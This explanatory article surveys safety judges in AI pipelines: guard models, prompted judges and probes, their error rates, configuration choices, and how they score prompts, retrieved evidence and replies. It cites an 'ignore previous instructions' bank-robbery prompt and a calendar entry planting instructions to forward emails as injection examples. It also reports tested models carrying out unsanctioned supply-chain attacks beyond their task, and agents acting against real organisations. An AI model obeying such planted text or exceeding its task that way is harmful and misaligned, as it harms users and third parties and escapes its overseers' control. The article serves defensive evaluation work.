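# Safety judges in AI pipelines: how separate classifiers score evidence and responses

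## What a safety judge is and where it sits in a pipeline

A safety judge is a model that scores text for harm and is separate from the model that answers the user. The answering model may be a chat assistant or an agent that searches the web and runs tools. The judge takes a user's request, a retrieved document or a reply and returns a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe", often with a numerical score and the name of the rule the text breaks. The rules form the judge's policy, a written definition of what counts as unsafe that differs from product to product.

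Companies use judges to block text in live products, and researchers use them to count harmful replies in evaluations. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) note in *Know Thy Judge* that people would ideally do both jobs but could not do either at the scale required.

Developers train answering models to refuse harmful requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind adds a second model because current training methods do not make refusals robust enough. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the firm Astroware AI, points out that a company can also update, calibrate, monitor and deploy a separate judge without changing the assistant. The company can test the judge alone, too. For example, Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service with an endpoint that runs the configured checks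 on a message without generating a reply.

Replacing one judge with another is fairly easy. *AI Guardrails*, deepset's tutorial for the Haystack software library, runs judges from Meta, IBM, Google and NVIDIA through the same component. The developer does have to change the pattern that the software looks for, because Meta's Llama Guard returns "unsafe" for a bad message, whereas IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma return "Yes". The component also lets a developer choose the harm categories for Llama Guard but not for ShieldGemma.

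### The path of one request

The same tutorial builds a small question-answering system over 151 documents about the Seven Wonders of the Ancient World. When a user asks who Pliny the Elder was, a retriever finds relevant passages, a prompt builder combines them with the question in one message, and the answering model writes a reply from it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A judge can check this pipeline at three points, which are the user's prompt, the evidence (the passages, search results and tool outputs that the answering model relies on), and the response.

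A judge on the prompt runs before the answering model does. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers only this position. But a harmless prompt can still draw a harmful reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo, a reply that falls under criminal planning. The paper treats prompts and responses as separate classification tasks because users generally ask for information and assistants generally provide it.

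Evidence often comes from third parties. A web page may contain harmful material, or it may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions that an attacker planted for the answering model to follow. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes checks that filter retrieved documents and checks on the arguments and results of tool calls, though it lists input and output checks as the most common.

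A judge's position in the pipeline determines what it scores. In deepset's pipeline, the judge comes after the prompt builder, so it scores the question and the passages as a single message. When the user's question is an order to ignore previous instructions and plan a bank robbery, Llama Guard 4 returns "unsafe". The message doesn't reach the answering model, because only the judge's "safe" output connects to it. The verdict doesn't show whether the question or one of the passages caused it, so the system has to reject the whole message. If a judge scored each passage separately, the system could drop a bad passage and answer from the rest.

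A judge that scores responses usually needs to see the prompt too, because some replies look innocent on their own. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines response moderation as deciding whether a reply is unsafe given the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared two systems. One had a judge for prompts and another that saw only replies. The other had a single judge that scored the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the answering model was still generating the reply. Testers trying to break the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the pair of judges and 2 in 226,000 against the single judge. The single judge's rate was about half that of the pair, but a count of two is weak evidence, and the systems guarded different Claude models,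 a difference that the team considers minor.

When a judge flags something, the system can block the request and show a refusal, or remove the flagged document. It can also alter the text and continue. The project page of *NeMo Guardrails*, an open-source library, gives masking sensitive data as an example. The system can also log the case for later review, or escalate it to a person or a judge that is more expensive to run.

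A judge can flag much more text if it escalates that text to a stronger judge instead of triggering a refusal. In one design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a judge that used little compute escalated about 10% of traffic, far more than a product could refuse. The team set the stronger judge's threshold, the score at or above which a text counts as unsafe, so that it would flag only 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

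### Guard models, prompted judges and probes

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts, responses or both. To make the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues had Meta's in-house red team, staff who normally attack the company's own models, label 13,997 prompts and responses against six harm categories. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of that set. Training sets have since grown. Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2 trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million prompt-response pairs, according to *TRACE* (2026), and *Shieldstral* (2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 54.1 million samples. Most guard models are small, which makes them fast and cheap to run. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reports that the faster mode of one family, built to protect agents, takes 45 to 57 milliseconds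 per text.

A prompted judge is a general language model with instructions to act as a safety judge. Kramár and colleagues appended each user request to a fixed detection prompt, sent the combined text to a Gemini model and parsed the decision from its answer. They tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement. General models handle unfamiliar kinds of text better, but running one as capable as the answering model on every exchange could double the cost of the service. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) tested both kinds of judge on records of agents' actions. A prompted Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored higher than Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, which have 8 and 12 billion. It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from size alone, because Meta designed the original Llama Guard for conversations rather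 than agents' logs.

A probe is a small classifier trained to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones using a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes for every token as it processes a prompt, instead of the text itself. It can be as simple as a logistic regression. Because the answering model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. On requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed comparably to prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also found that earlier probe designs, trained on short inputs, did badly on long ones. A probe also lacks some of the independence that makes a separate judge attractive. It is fitted to one answering model's activations, so a new version of that model may need a new probe.

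### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can flag a safe text or pass an unsafe one. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 texts, 100 of them unsafe, and a judge has scored them all. The mix of texts in the table below is invented, but the error rates are the ones Eiras and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3.

| | Judged unsafe (positive) | Judged safe (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 96 | 4 | 100 |
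| Truly safe | 108 | 792 | 900 |
| Total | 204 | 796 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all texts that are truly unsafe, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe texts that the judge labels safe, here 4 of 100, or 4%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of unsafe texts that the judge labels unsafe, here 96%. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that the judge labels unsafe, here 108 of 900, or 12%. Specificity is the share of safe texts that the judge labels safe, here 88%.

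Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly unsafe: 96 of 204, or 47%. So more than half of this judge's flags are wrong even though it misjudges only 12% of the safe texts, because there are nine times as many safe texts as unsafe ones; with equal numbers of each, precision would be 89%. Papers often combine precision and sensitivity into one figure, F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

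For the table it comes to 63%.

The error rates taken from Eiras and colleagues are rough because they tested each judge on only 50 unsafe and 50 safe replies. A false negative rate of 4% therefore means two missed unsafe replies. Larger differences between judges are more informative, but accuracy alone can hide them. ShieldGemma classified 70% of the same replies correctly, yet it missed half of the unsafe ones while flagging only 10% of the safe ones.

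### The same mistake in a gate and in a measurement

A safety judge can screen live requests or label outputs in an evaluation. Cunningham and colleagues used judges for both purposes in one study. Their classifiers guarded Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other language models then graded the replies that testers extracted, counting a reply as harmful if its score on a list of criteria was at least half the score of a model without safeguards.

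When a judge acts as a gate, each mistake affects a particular exchange. If the table recorded one day's requests, 108 people with legitimate questions would be refused, perhaps a nurse asking about overdoses or an engineer analysing malware, and 4 harmful requests would go through. Reducing one kind of error does not help the people harmed by the other, and how to weigh the two depends on the harm in question and the amount of innocent traffic. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary requests unrelated to hacking. Even small refusal rates can hold a system back. Cunningham and colleagues write that the use of Anthropic's earlier classifiers was limited because they refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

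In an evaluation, a judge's errors distort the measured rate of unsafe replies but don't cause any refusals. If the 1,000 texts were an assistant's replies to test prompts, the measured rate would be 20.4% when the true rate was 10%. A developer might then delay a sound model or spend months trying to fix a fault it doesn't have. Opposite errors can cancel out. A judge that missed 50 unsafe replies and flagged 50 safe ones would produce the correct rate of 10%, but it would make a poor gate because it would let through half of the unsafe replies.

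Misses are the more worrying error when an evaluation tests resistance to attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that the judge counts as producing an unsafe response. A judge that overlooks harmful replies lowers this rate without making the model safer, and Eiras and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security. If a company releases a model based on such a figure, a single lenient judge affects everyone who later uses it.

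The same judge can be used to evaluate a system during development and to monitor it in production. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges*, for instance, recommends its whole-conversation judges for both. Settings that suit one purpose may well be wrong for the other.

### A short history, and what is in use in 2026

The first tools of this kind moderated online content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. When Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, Inan and colleagues explained that existing services, including OpenAI's, suited chat assistants poorly because they did not distinguish the risk in a user's message from the risk in an assistant's. Each service also enforced a fixed policy and ran on a small model of an older type,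 and developers could not fine-tune it because they had access only through an API. Llama Guard took the policy as part of its input, and Meta published its weights. Inan and colleagues also described it as the first to treat prompts and responses as two separate tasks.

In 2024 researchers released several classifiers that became common judges in safety benchmarks, including WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier for HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models. The HarmBench classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Developers validated these classifiers unevenly. Eiras and colleagues report that HarmBench's developers initially validated theirs on 600 human-labelled samples, and that Meta did not disclose how many it used for Llama Guard 3.

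Two safety judges released in the autumn of 2025 are still points of comparison. In September, Alibaba's Qwen team announced Qwen3Guard, which classifies prompts and responses and assigns a risk level (Qwen, 2025). One variant scores a reply token by token as it appears (*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, 2026). In October, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. According to 01net's *gpt-oss-safeguard, il nuovo passo di OpenAI verso la sicurezza open-source*, it takes the developer's own policy together with the text and writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

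New guard models have kept coming in 2026. The French company Mistral published Shieldstral in August, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of harm categories suits every product, since the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Its operators therefore write the policy as a yes-or-no question. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives these average F1 scores on text benchmarks:

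| Guard model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Shieldstral (3B) | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 84.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 84.0% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety (4B) | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 69.1% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 54.7% |

Mistral produced the figures itself, and the top four are too close together for their order to mean much. The gap between them and the two older families is stronger evidence of a real difference.

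The largest developers also run their own judges. Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's latest design uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested this system in a shadow deployment, in which the judge scores live traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, which it would have refused if it had been active, while the earlier version refused 0.38%. The 0.05% figure alone does not show how many of those refusals would have been correct.

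## What can be configured: the policy, the question, the labels and the model

How much a judge flags depends on its settings as well as its training. Whoever runs it chooses the policy, the wording of the question, how its labels count and, if it returns a number, the threshold. Any of these choices can change the verdict on the same text.

### From a text to a score

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a number that can be positive or negative, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Some judges turn this step into a score. The software gives the model a text and a question with two possible answers, then reads the logits of those two answers before the model writes anything. Mistral's guard model uses the words "yes" and "no", and *Shieldstral* defines its score as:

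s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the question is whether a message promotes violence, and the model computes a logit of 2.1 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no". Then exp(2.1) is 8.17, exp(0.7) is 2.01, and the score is 8.17 / 10.18, or 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, the message counts as unsafe. The score depends only on the gap between the logits, so 12.1 and 10.7 would give the same score. If a different wording of the question lowered the "yes" logit to 0.3, the score would fall to 0.40 and the same message would pass.

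The formula ignores every token except "yes" and "no". A model might give "yes" a probability of 4% and "no" a probability of 1% because most of the probability is on tokens that would begin an explanation. Its score would still be 0.80, the same as if it had given them 80% and 20%. Mistral trained Shieldstral to answer with one of the two words, so this should rarely affect its scores, but it is more of a risk with a prompted judge. A score of 0.80 means that 80% of such texts are harmful only if the judge is well calibrated.

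A high score indicates a problem only if "yes" is the bad answer to the question. Some of Shieldstral's training questions ask whether a reply is a refusal, and about 30% of the questions written for images are inverted, as in "Is this image safe from violence?" A developer who inverted a question but forgot to swap the labels would block harmless texts and pass harmful ones.

Many judges, including Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, return only a label, while ShieldGemma and Shieldstral return a score. A label alone gives developers no threshold to adjust, but those who run the model's weights themselves can usually read the logits behind it.

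### Fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

Developers often train a guard model on a single list of harm categories, which the model then applies to every text. Teams that use the model don't have to write a policy, and those running the same version apply the same rules. But the list may not suit their product, and using a single list makes training data harder to pool because public datasets categorize harm differently.

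Other models take the policy as an input. *Shieldstral* compares eleven guard models and classifies five as designed for policies that operators change at run time. The surrounding software also affects what a developer can change. The comparison counts Llama Guard 4 as fixed and ShieldGemma as adaptive, but deepset's software component lets a developer choose the categories for Llama Guard and not for ShieldGemma.

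### Shieldstral: one question at a time

A request to Shieldstral has a fixed system message and three fields. The instruction field describes the kind of check and how strict it should be. The query field holds one yes-or-no question, such as whether a response promotes physical violence. The document field holds the material to judge, which can be a prompt, a response, both, or an image with or without text. The model produces one score per question, so an operator with ten separate rules must run it ten times or ask a broader question.

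Of the 54.1 million training samples, 45.2 million came from public text datasets, 4.4 million were texts rewritten by a language model, and 4.5 million included images. Mistral converted all of them to the same three-field format. For each dataset, a language model wrote many versions of the instruction, and the training software picked one at random for each sample. The instructions specified strict judgments for jailbreak data and lenient ones for data on response quality. An operator can therefore try to adjust the judge through the instruction as well as the threshold. Mistral's experiments compare training stages and methods, but they don't measure how much changing "strict" to "lenient" affects the verdicts.

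Mistral also trained the model to distinguish between kinds of harm by pairing the same text with several questions, including some where the correct answer was "no" even though the text was harmful. For example, one sample suggests waiting until people are asleep and setting the place on fire. The correct answer is "yes" if the question is about encouraging physical violence and "no" if it is about a neighbouring category. Mistral then used a language model to check the labels of the public datasets, and dropped the samples where the model's answer differed from the label. This must have removed many mistakes, but it probably also removed some difficult samples that were labelled correctly but that the checking model got wrong.

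To test how judges handle unfamiliar policies, Mistral drew up a second set of categories, with 52 narrow ones inside 12 broad groups. For each category, a language model rewrote a safe text twice, once to break that category's rule and once to break a neighbouring rule. The judge then classified each version by whether it broke the first rule. Both versions are harmful, so a judge with fixed categories can apply its own policy correctly and still give the wrong answer. For example, if the question is about assault, a judge that labels a text about kidnapping "unsafe" is marked wrong.

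With a threshold of 0.5, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on this test, against 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion parameters. That is a good result for a model of 3 billion parameters. However, Mistral built the test with the same rewriting method that produced part of the training data, though it used different language models. Ten of the test's 12 broad groups also have a counterpart in the training categories. The test shows that Shieldstral can apply new boundaries between mostly familiar harms. A rule such as a bank's ban on investment advice would be further from those harms, and the score is little help in predicting how well the model would enforce it.

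### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's judge works from a longer document. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned both sizes of the judge from its open gpt-oss models. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high and can read the reasoning afterwards. The developer also chooses the length of the policy, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the organisation ROOST, includes advice on this.

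OpenAI's main test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them.

| Model | Exact match on all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal judge) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 32.1% |

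The figures look low partly because a text counts as correct only if the judge is right on every policy. A judge that was right 92% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only 43% of texts. The comparison between models is more useful. Training raised the scores of the two gpt-oss models by 11 to 14 points here, but only by about 2.5 to 4 points of F1 on two older public datasets. The training seems to help most when the judge has to distinguish between several policies.

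Size mattered less. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, the 20-billion-parameter version scored 79.9% and the larger one 79.3%.

OpenAI recommends training a dedicated classifier in some cases, because classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company with a complex, stable policy and the money to label data may prefer this option. Gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning also takes time and computing power, whereas Shieldstral needs only one step per question. The written reasoning can also be wrong about the policy, because OpenAI put no direct training pressure on it. It can help a reviewer find out how a rule was misread, but it isn't a reliable record of why the model chose a label.

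### What an average F1 score hides

Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard have the same average F1 on standard text benchmarks, but the detailed results in *Shieldstral* show that the two judges perform quite differently. The language rows below come from two multilingual benchmarks, and the category rows come from the test of unfamiliar policies.

| F1 | Shieldstral (3B) | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) |
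|---|---|---|
| **Standard text benchmarks, average** | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| English prompts | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| Arabic prompts | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| Indonesian prompts | 55.5% | 78.5% |
| **Unfamiliar policies, average** | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Attacks on groups | 93.9% | 65.0% |
| Defamation | 91.9% | 67.6% |
| State security | 74.4% | 91.1% |

A company with Indonesian users would do much better with OpenAI's model on prompts, and one that moderates hate speech might prefer Mistral's, but the average scores don't show either difference. Some category scores may reflect a badly matched question or policy prompt more than a weakness of the judge, but a developer would still want to know them before choosing.

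F1 also conceals which kind of mistake a judge makes. Mistral measured successive versions of its model on a validation set of unfamiliar policies:

| Version | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Trained on public and rewritten data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Final combination | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The first version missed more than half of the violations. The second found nearly all of them, but about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Mistral then merged the weights of both versions with those of a general model. The result was somewhat less sensitive than the second version but much more precise. The second version might still have suited a service that sends flags to human reviewers, despite its lower F1.

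The share of unsafe texts in the test also affects F1. The base model, before any safety training, answered "no" to everything in that validation set and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the samples were violations. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would have had an F1 of about 77%, well above the version trained on public data. A useful judge's F1 also depends heavily on this share. At the rates in the worked example for Llama Guard 3 (96% sensitivity and a 12% false positive rate), F1 is 63% when a tenth of the texts are unsafe and 92% when half are.

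### The wording of the question

Rewording the instructions to a prompted judge can affect the result even when the meaning seems the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every reply under twelve prompts. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour in the request. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to break the reply into separate claims or asked for an overall judgment, and in whether they gave the judge the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

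The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the judge prompts. Most of the variation came from the prompts' wording, not from the two deliberate differences. One prompt began "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and produced a rate of 17.8%. Another began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level" and produced a rate of 35.1%.

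Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" may have made the judge stricter. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third wording also gave high rates when the prompt assigned no role.

The effect was uneven. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across the twelve prompts. Much of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the benchmark. Their rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category's rate moved by more than 5.4. The rate for requests about chemical and biological weapons moved by 4.3. People also disagree about how much of a song or book a model may reproduce, which probably helps explain why a judge's answer there depends on phrasing. An evaluation limited to weapons or hacking would probably give much steadier results.

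The study shows that a harmful-response rate is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's prompt. The safest and least safe of the six models ranked the same under all twelve prompts, but the order of some models in the middle changed. Changing the judge model as well added more variation. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was most accurate.

Mistral trained Shieldstral on many phrasings because this should make a guard model less sensitive to wording. But its test of unfamiliar policies used one fixed question per category, so the result doesn't show whether the training worked. An operator could check by asking the same question in five or six ways and counting how many verdicts change.

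### When a judge has three labels

A gate has to block or pass a text, and an evaluation usually counts it as safe or unsafe. Some judges have a third label for cases in between, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in Chinese. The team wrote 538 risky queries based on a safety policy, then disguised them in 21 ways to make another 8,877, for example by splitting a sentence into fragments or wrapping it in a role-play. Four models answered every query. The team labelled each of the 37,660 replies safe, unsafe or disputed, and tested seven guard models against those labels.

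Three large language models proposed the reference labels, and a fourth reviewed the replies on which they disagreed. Human experts checked a sample, ranging from 20% of the replies with unanimous labels to 80% of those on which all three models differed. The labels therefore depend partly on the output of other models, and an error that all three shared could easily go uncorrected. Only 465 replies remained disputed, and the team excluded them when calculating error rates.

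The results for replies to the disguised queries were:

| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 50.3% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 62.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 57.1% |
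| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 53.1% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 65.0% |

The team converted every judge's output to the benchmark's three labels and mapped Qwen3Guard's middle label to "disputed". Qwen3Guard was the only one of the seven judges with a middle label, so only its rates depend on the mapping. The dataset contains 7,040 unsafe and 28,003 safe replies to disguised queries. Of these, counting "disputed" as unsafe catches about 1,040 more unsafe replies and wrongly flags about 2,270 more safe ones, so roughly a third of these replies in Qwen3Guard's middle category were unsafe.

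Which mapping is better depends on the measure. Counting these replies as unsafe raises F1 from 52.6% to 54.8% but lowers accuracy from 83.6% to 80.1%. The choice would also change the share of replies that an evaluation reports as unsafe. That share was about 20% according to the reference labels, while Qwen3Guard's labels would have given about 15% with the safe mapping and 24% with the unsafe mapping.

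*Shieldstral* averages Qwen3Guard's results over the strict and loose modes, so its scores for that model don't match any configuration a developer could run. Developers building a gate would do better to look at the two modes separately, because a children's service might accept the false alarms of strict mode but a tool for novelists probably wouldn't.

PolyGuard flagged 69% of the safe replies but only 43% of the unsafe ones, which is worse than flagging at random. A judge that reacted to the request instead of the reply could produce this pattern, because models tend to refuse openly harmful requests and answer well-disguised ones. Yang and colleagues do not test that explanation for PolyGuard, but they did find judges that relied on the apparent task. For example, YuFeng-XGuard passed a faithful translation of a sentence glamorising smoking, which broke the benchmark's policy, apparently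 because translation looked harmless. PolyGuard did much better in Mistral's tests on other data, with an F1 of 81.3% on Chinese replies. When results differ this much, a developer should check how the software passes the request and reply to the judge, and which part of the judge's output the software reads, before rejecting the model.

### Settings that make a result reproducible

Someone who wants to repeat an evaluation needs the judge's exact version, its prompt template and the policy text. They also need to know which parts of the exchange the judge received, how its labels became verdicts, and what threshold applied. Finally, they need to know what happened when the software couldn't read the judge's answer. For two of the tests above, the record would look roughly like this:

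| Setting | Shieldstral on unfamiliar policies | Zhang's HarmBench study |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Shieldstral, 3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6, through Amazon's Bedrock service |
| Prompt template | System message and three fields | Twelve prompts, published in full |
| Policy | One fixed question for each category | One definition of harm for all prompts |
| Visible context | The text in the document field | The request and the reply |
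| Label mapping | "Yes" counts as a violation | The judge's verdict, harmful or not harmful |
| Threshold | 0.5 | None |
| Unreadable output | Doesn't arise, because the software reads two logits | 4.6% of judgments, left out |

The record for a reasoning judge should also include the reasoning effort. Mistral ran gpt-oss-safeguard at the highest setting, so a developer who runs it at the lowest to save time can't assume the same F1.

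Unreadable output is the easiest item to overlook. Yang and colleagues couldn't convert 625 outputs from NeMo Guard and 119 from WildGuard to labels, and left them out of the error rates. An evaluation can do that, but a gate must still either show the reply or block it. Blocking every such reply will raise the gate's false positive rate above the published one, and letting them through may raise its false negative rate. Zhang recalculated the results with unreadable judgments counted first as safe and then as harmful, and reports that the conclusions held. However, some figures in that check don't match the main results. For example, the range for the model GLM-5 is 6.4 points in the check and 18.6 in the main table.

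Testing tools put some of these settings in configuration files. garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that probes language models for weaknesses, scores each output between 0 and 1 and counts a failure at 0.5 unless the user changes the threshold. PandaGuard, a research framework for jailbreak experiments, separates the attacker, the defence and the judge, so a researcher can replace the judge without changing the rest of the experiment. A report that names only the tool therefore omits settings such as the threshold and the judge.

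Software can also add text to the prompt. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that places the developer's policy in the system message and appends an instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Given Zhang's results, the record should include this instruction as well.

Yang and colleagues published most of what another team would need to check their figures, including the raw output of all seven judges, the converted labels, the judges' prompts and the exact model versions. Readers who disagree with the treatment of "disputed" can apply another mapping to the raw output without rerunning any models. But Yang and colleagues kept the detailed policy private, so outsiders cannot check whether a reference label follows from it.

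### Testing with the judge switched off

Evaluators sometimes remove the judge altogether. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people will install. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with OpenAI's classifiers for blocking this kind of activity switched off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

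These figures measure the model's behaviour with no classifiers active, so they don't show how often a user of the released product could get the same result, or that the classifiers fail. AISI notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the behaviour. AISI also cautions that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

Switching the classifiers off makes sense when testing what a model can do, because a classifier that stopped a run halfway would hide whether the model could have finished. In a statement about an earlier test, quoted by Mobile Europe, AISI said that it disables them to assess a model's maximum capability, and that these conditions do not reflect how companies release models to the public.

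Safeguards were also disabled in a later test, in which Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the disabled safeguards and the absence of human defenders among the institute's caveats. The result is evidence of the models' skill, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker with an ordinary account would succeed.

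Removing the classifiers is also risky if the test is not fully isolated. In the earlier test, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access and found that agents had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Two of those actions came from runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

An evaluator would have to run the same tasks with the classifier on and off to find out how much it helps. If attacks succeeded in 29% of runs without the classifier and 3% with it, the difference would be a fair estimate of its effect on those tasks. The evaluator would also need to log whether the model declined or the classifier intervened, because a blocked request and an ordinary refusal can look the same from outside. The comparison should also include harmless security work, since a classifier that blocked everything would reduce the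 attack success rate to zero.

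## Judging evidence: retrieved documents and tool outputs

Evidence, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs, can cause harm in three ways, and a judge needs a different question for each.

Some documents are harmful in themselves, such as a web page with working instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer can have the judge check whether such a document breaks the policy, as it would for a reply.

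Other documents contain prompt injections. A calendar entry that tells an assistant to forward the user's emails contains nothing violent or hateful, so a judge with an ordinary list of harm categories will probably pass it. The judge would do better to check whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't request, and for that it needs to see the request too.

A harmless document can also lead to a harmful answer. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) describe a model that turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. A judge would be wrong to flag the passage, which is fine for almost any other question. The harm first appears in the response, so a judge has to check the response.

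### Safe documents and unsafe answers

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieved documents. For each question, a keyword search retrieved five documents, the most relevant paragraphs in English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2 then labelled the models' responses. Because Meta had trained it mainly on responses, it was less accurate on documents, so the team prompted Llama 3 70B to act as a second judge for those. They counted a document as unsafe only if both judges flagged it, and a set of five as unsafe if at least one of its documents was.

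Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The share of unsafe responses still rose sharply in most of the models, including when the documents were safe:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma (7B) | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

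If a system gives separate verdicts on the evidence and the response, an investigator can sort each case into one of four groups. The last column shows the rates for Llama 3 (8B) applied to 1,000 harmful questions.

| Evidence | Response | Where the fault probably lies | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | No fault found, but check why the model declined | 872 |
| Safe | Unsafe | The answering model; cleaning the document collection won't help | 75 |
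| Unsafe | Safe | The document collection or the search; the answering model coped | 36 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Probably both; repeat the request without the document | 17 |

Unsafe documents were much more likely than safe ones to lead to unsafe responses, but they were so rare that 82% of this model's unsafe responses followed safe documents. Screening only the documents would not have prevented most of the unsafe responses.

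The repeat test in the last row matters because an unsafe document doesn't always cause the unsafe response that follows it. This model gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of questions with safe documents, so it would probably have given some of those 17 unsafe responses anyway. Most of the unsafe documents were about malware, and models may also be more willing to answer questions on that subject.

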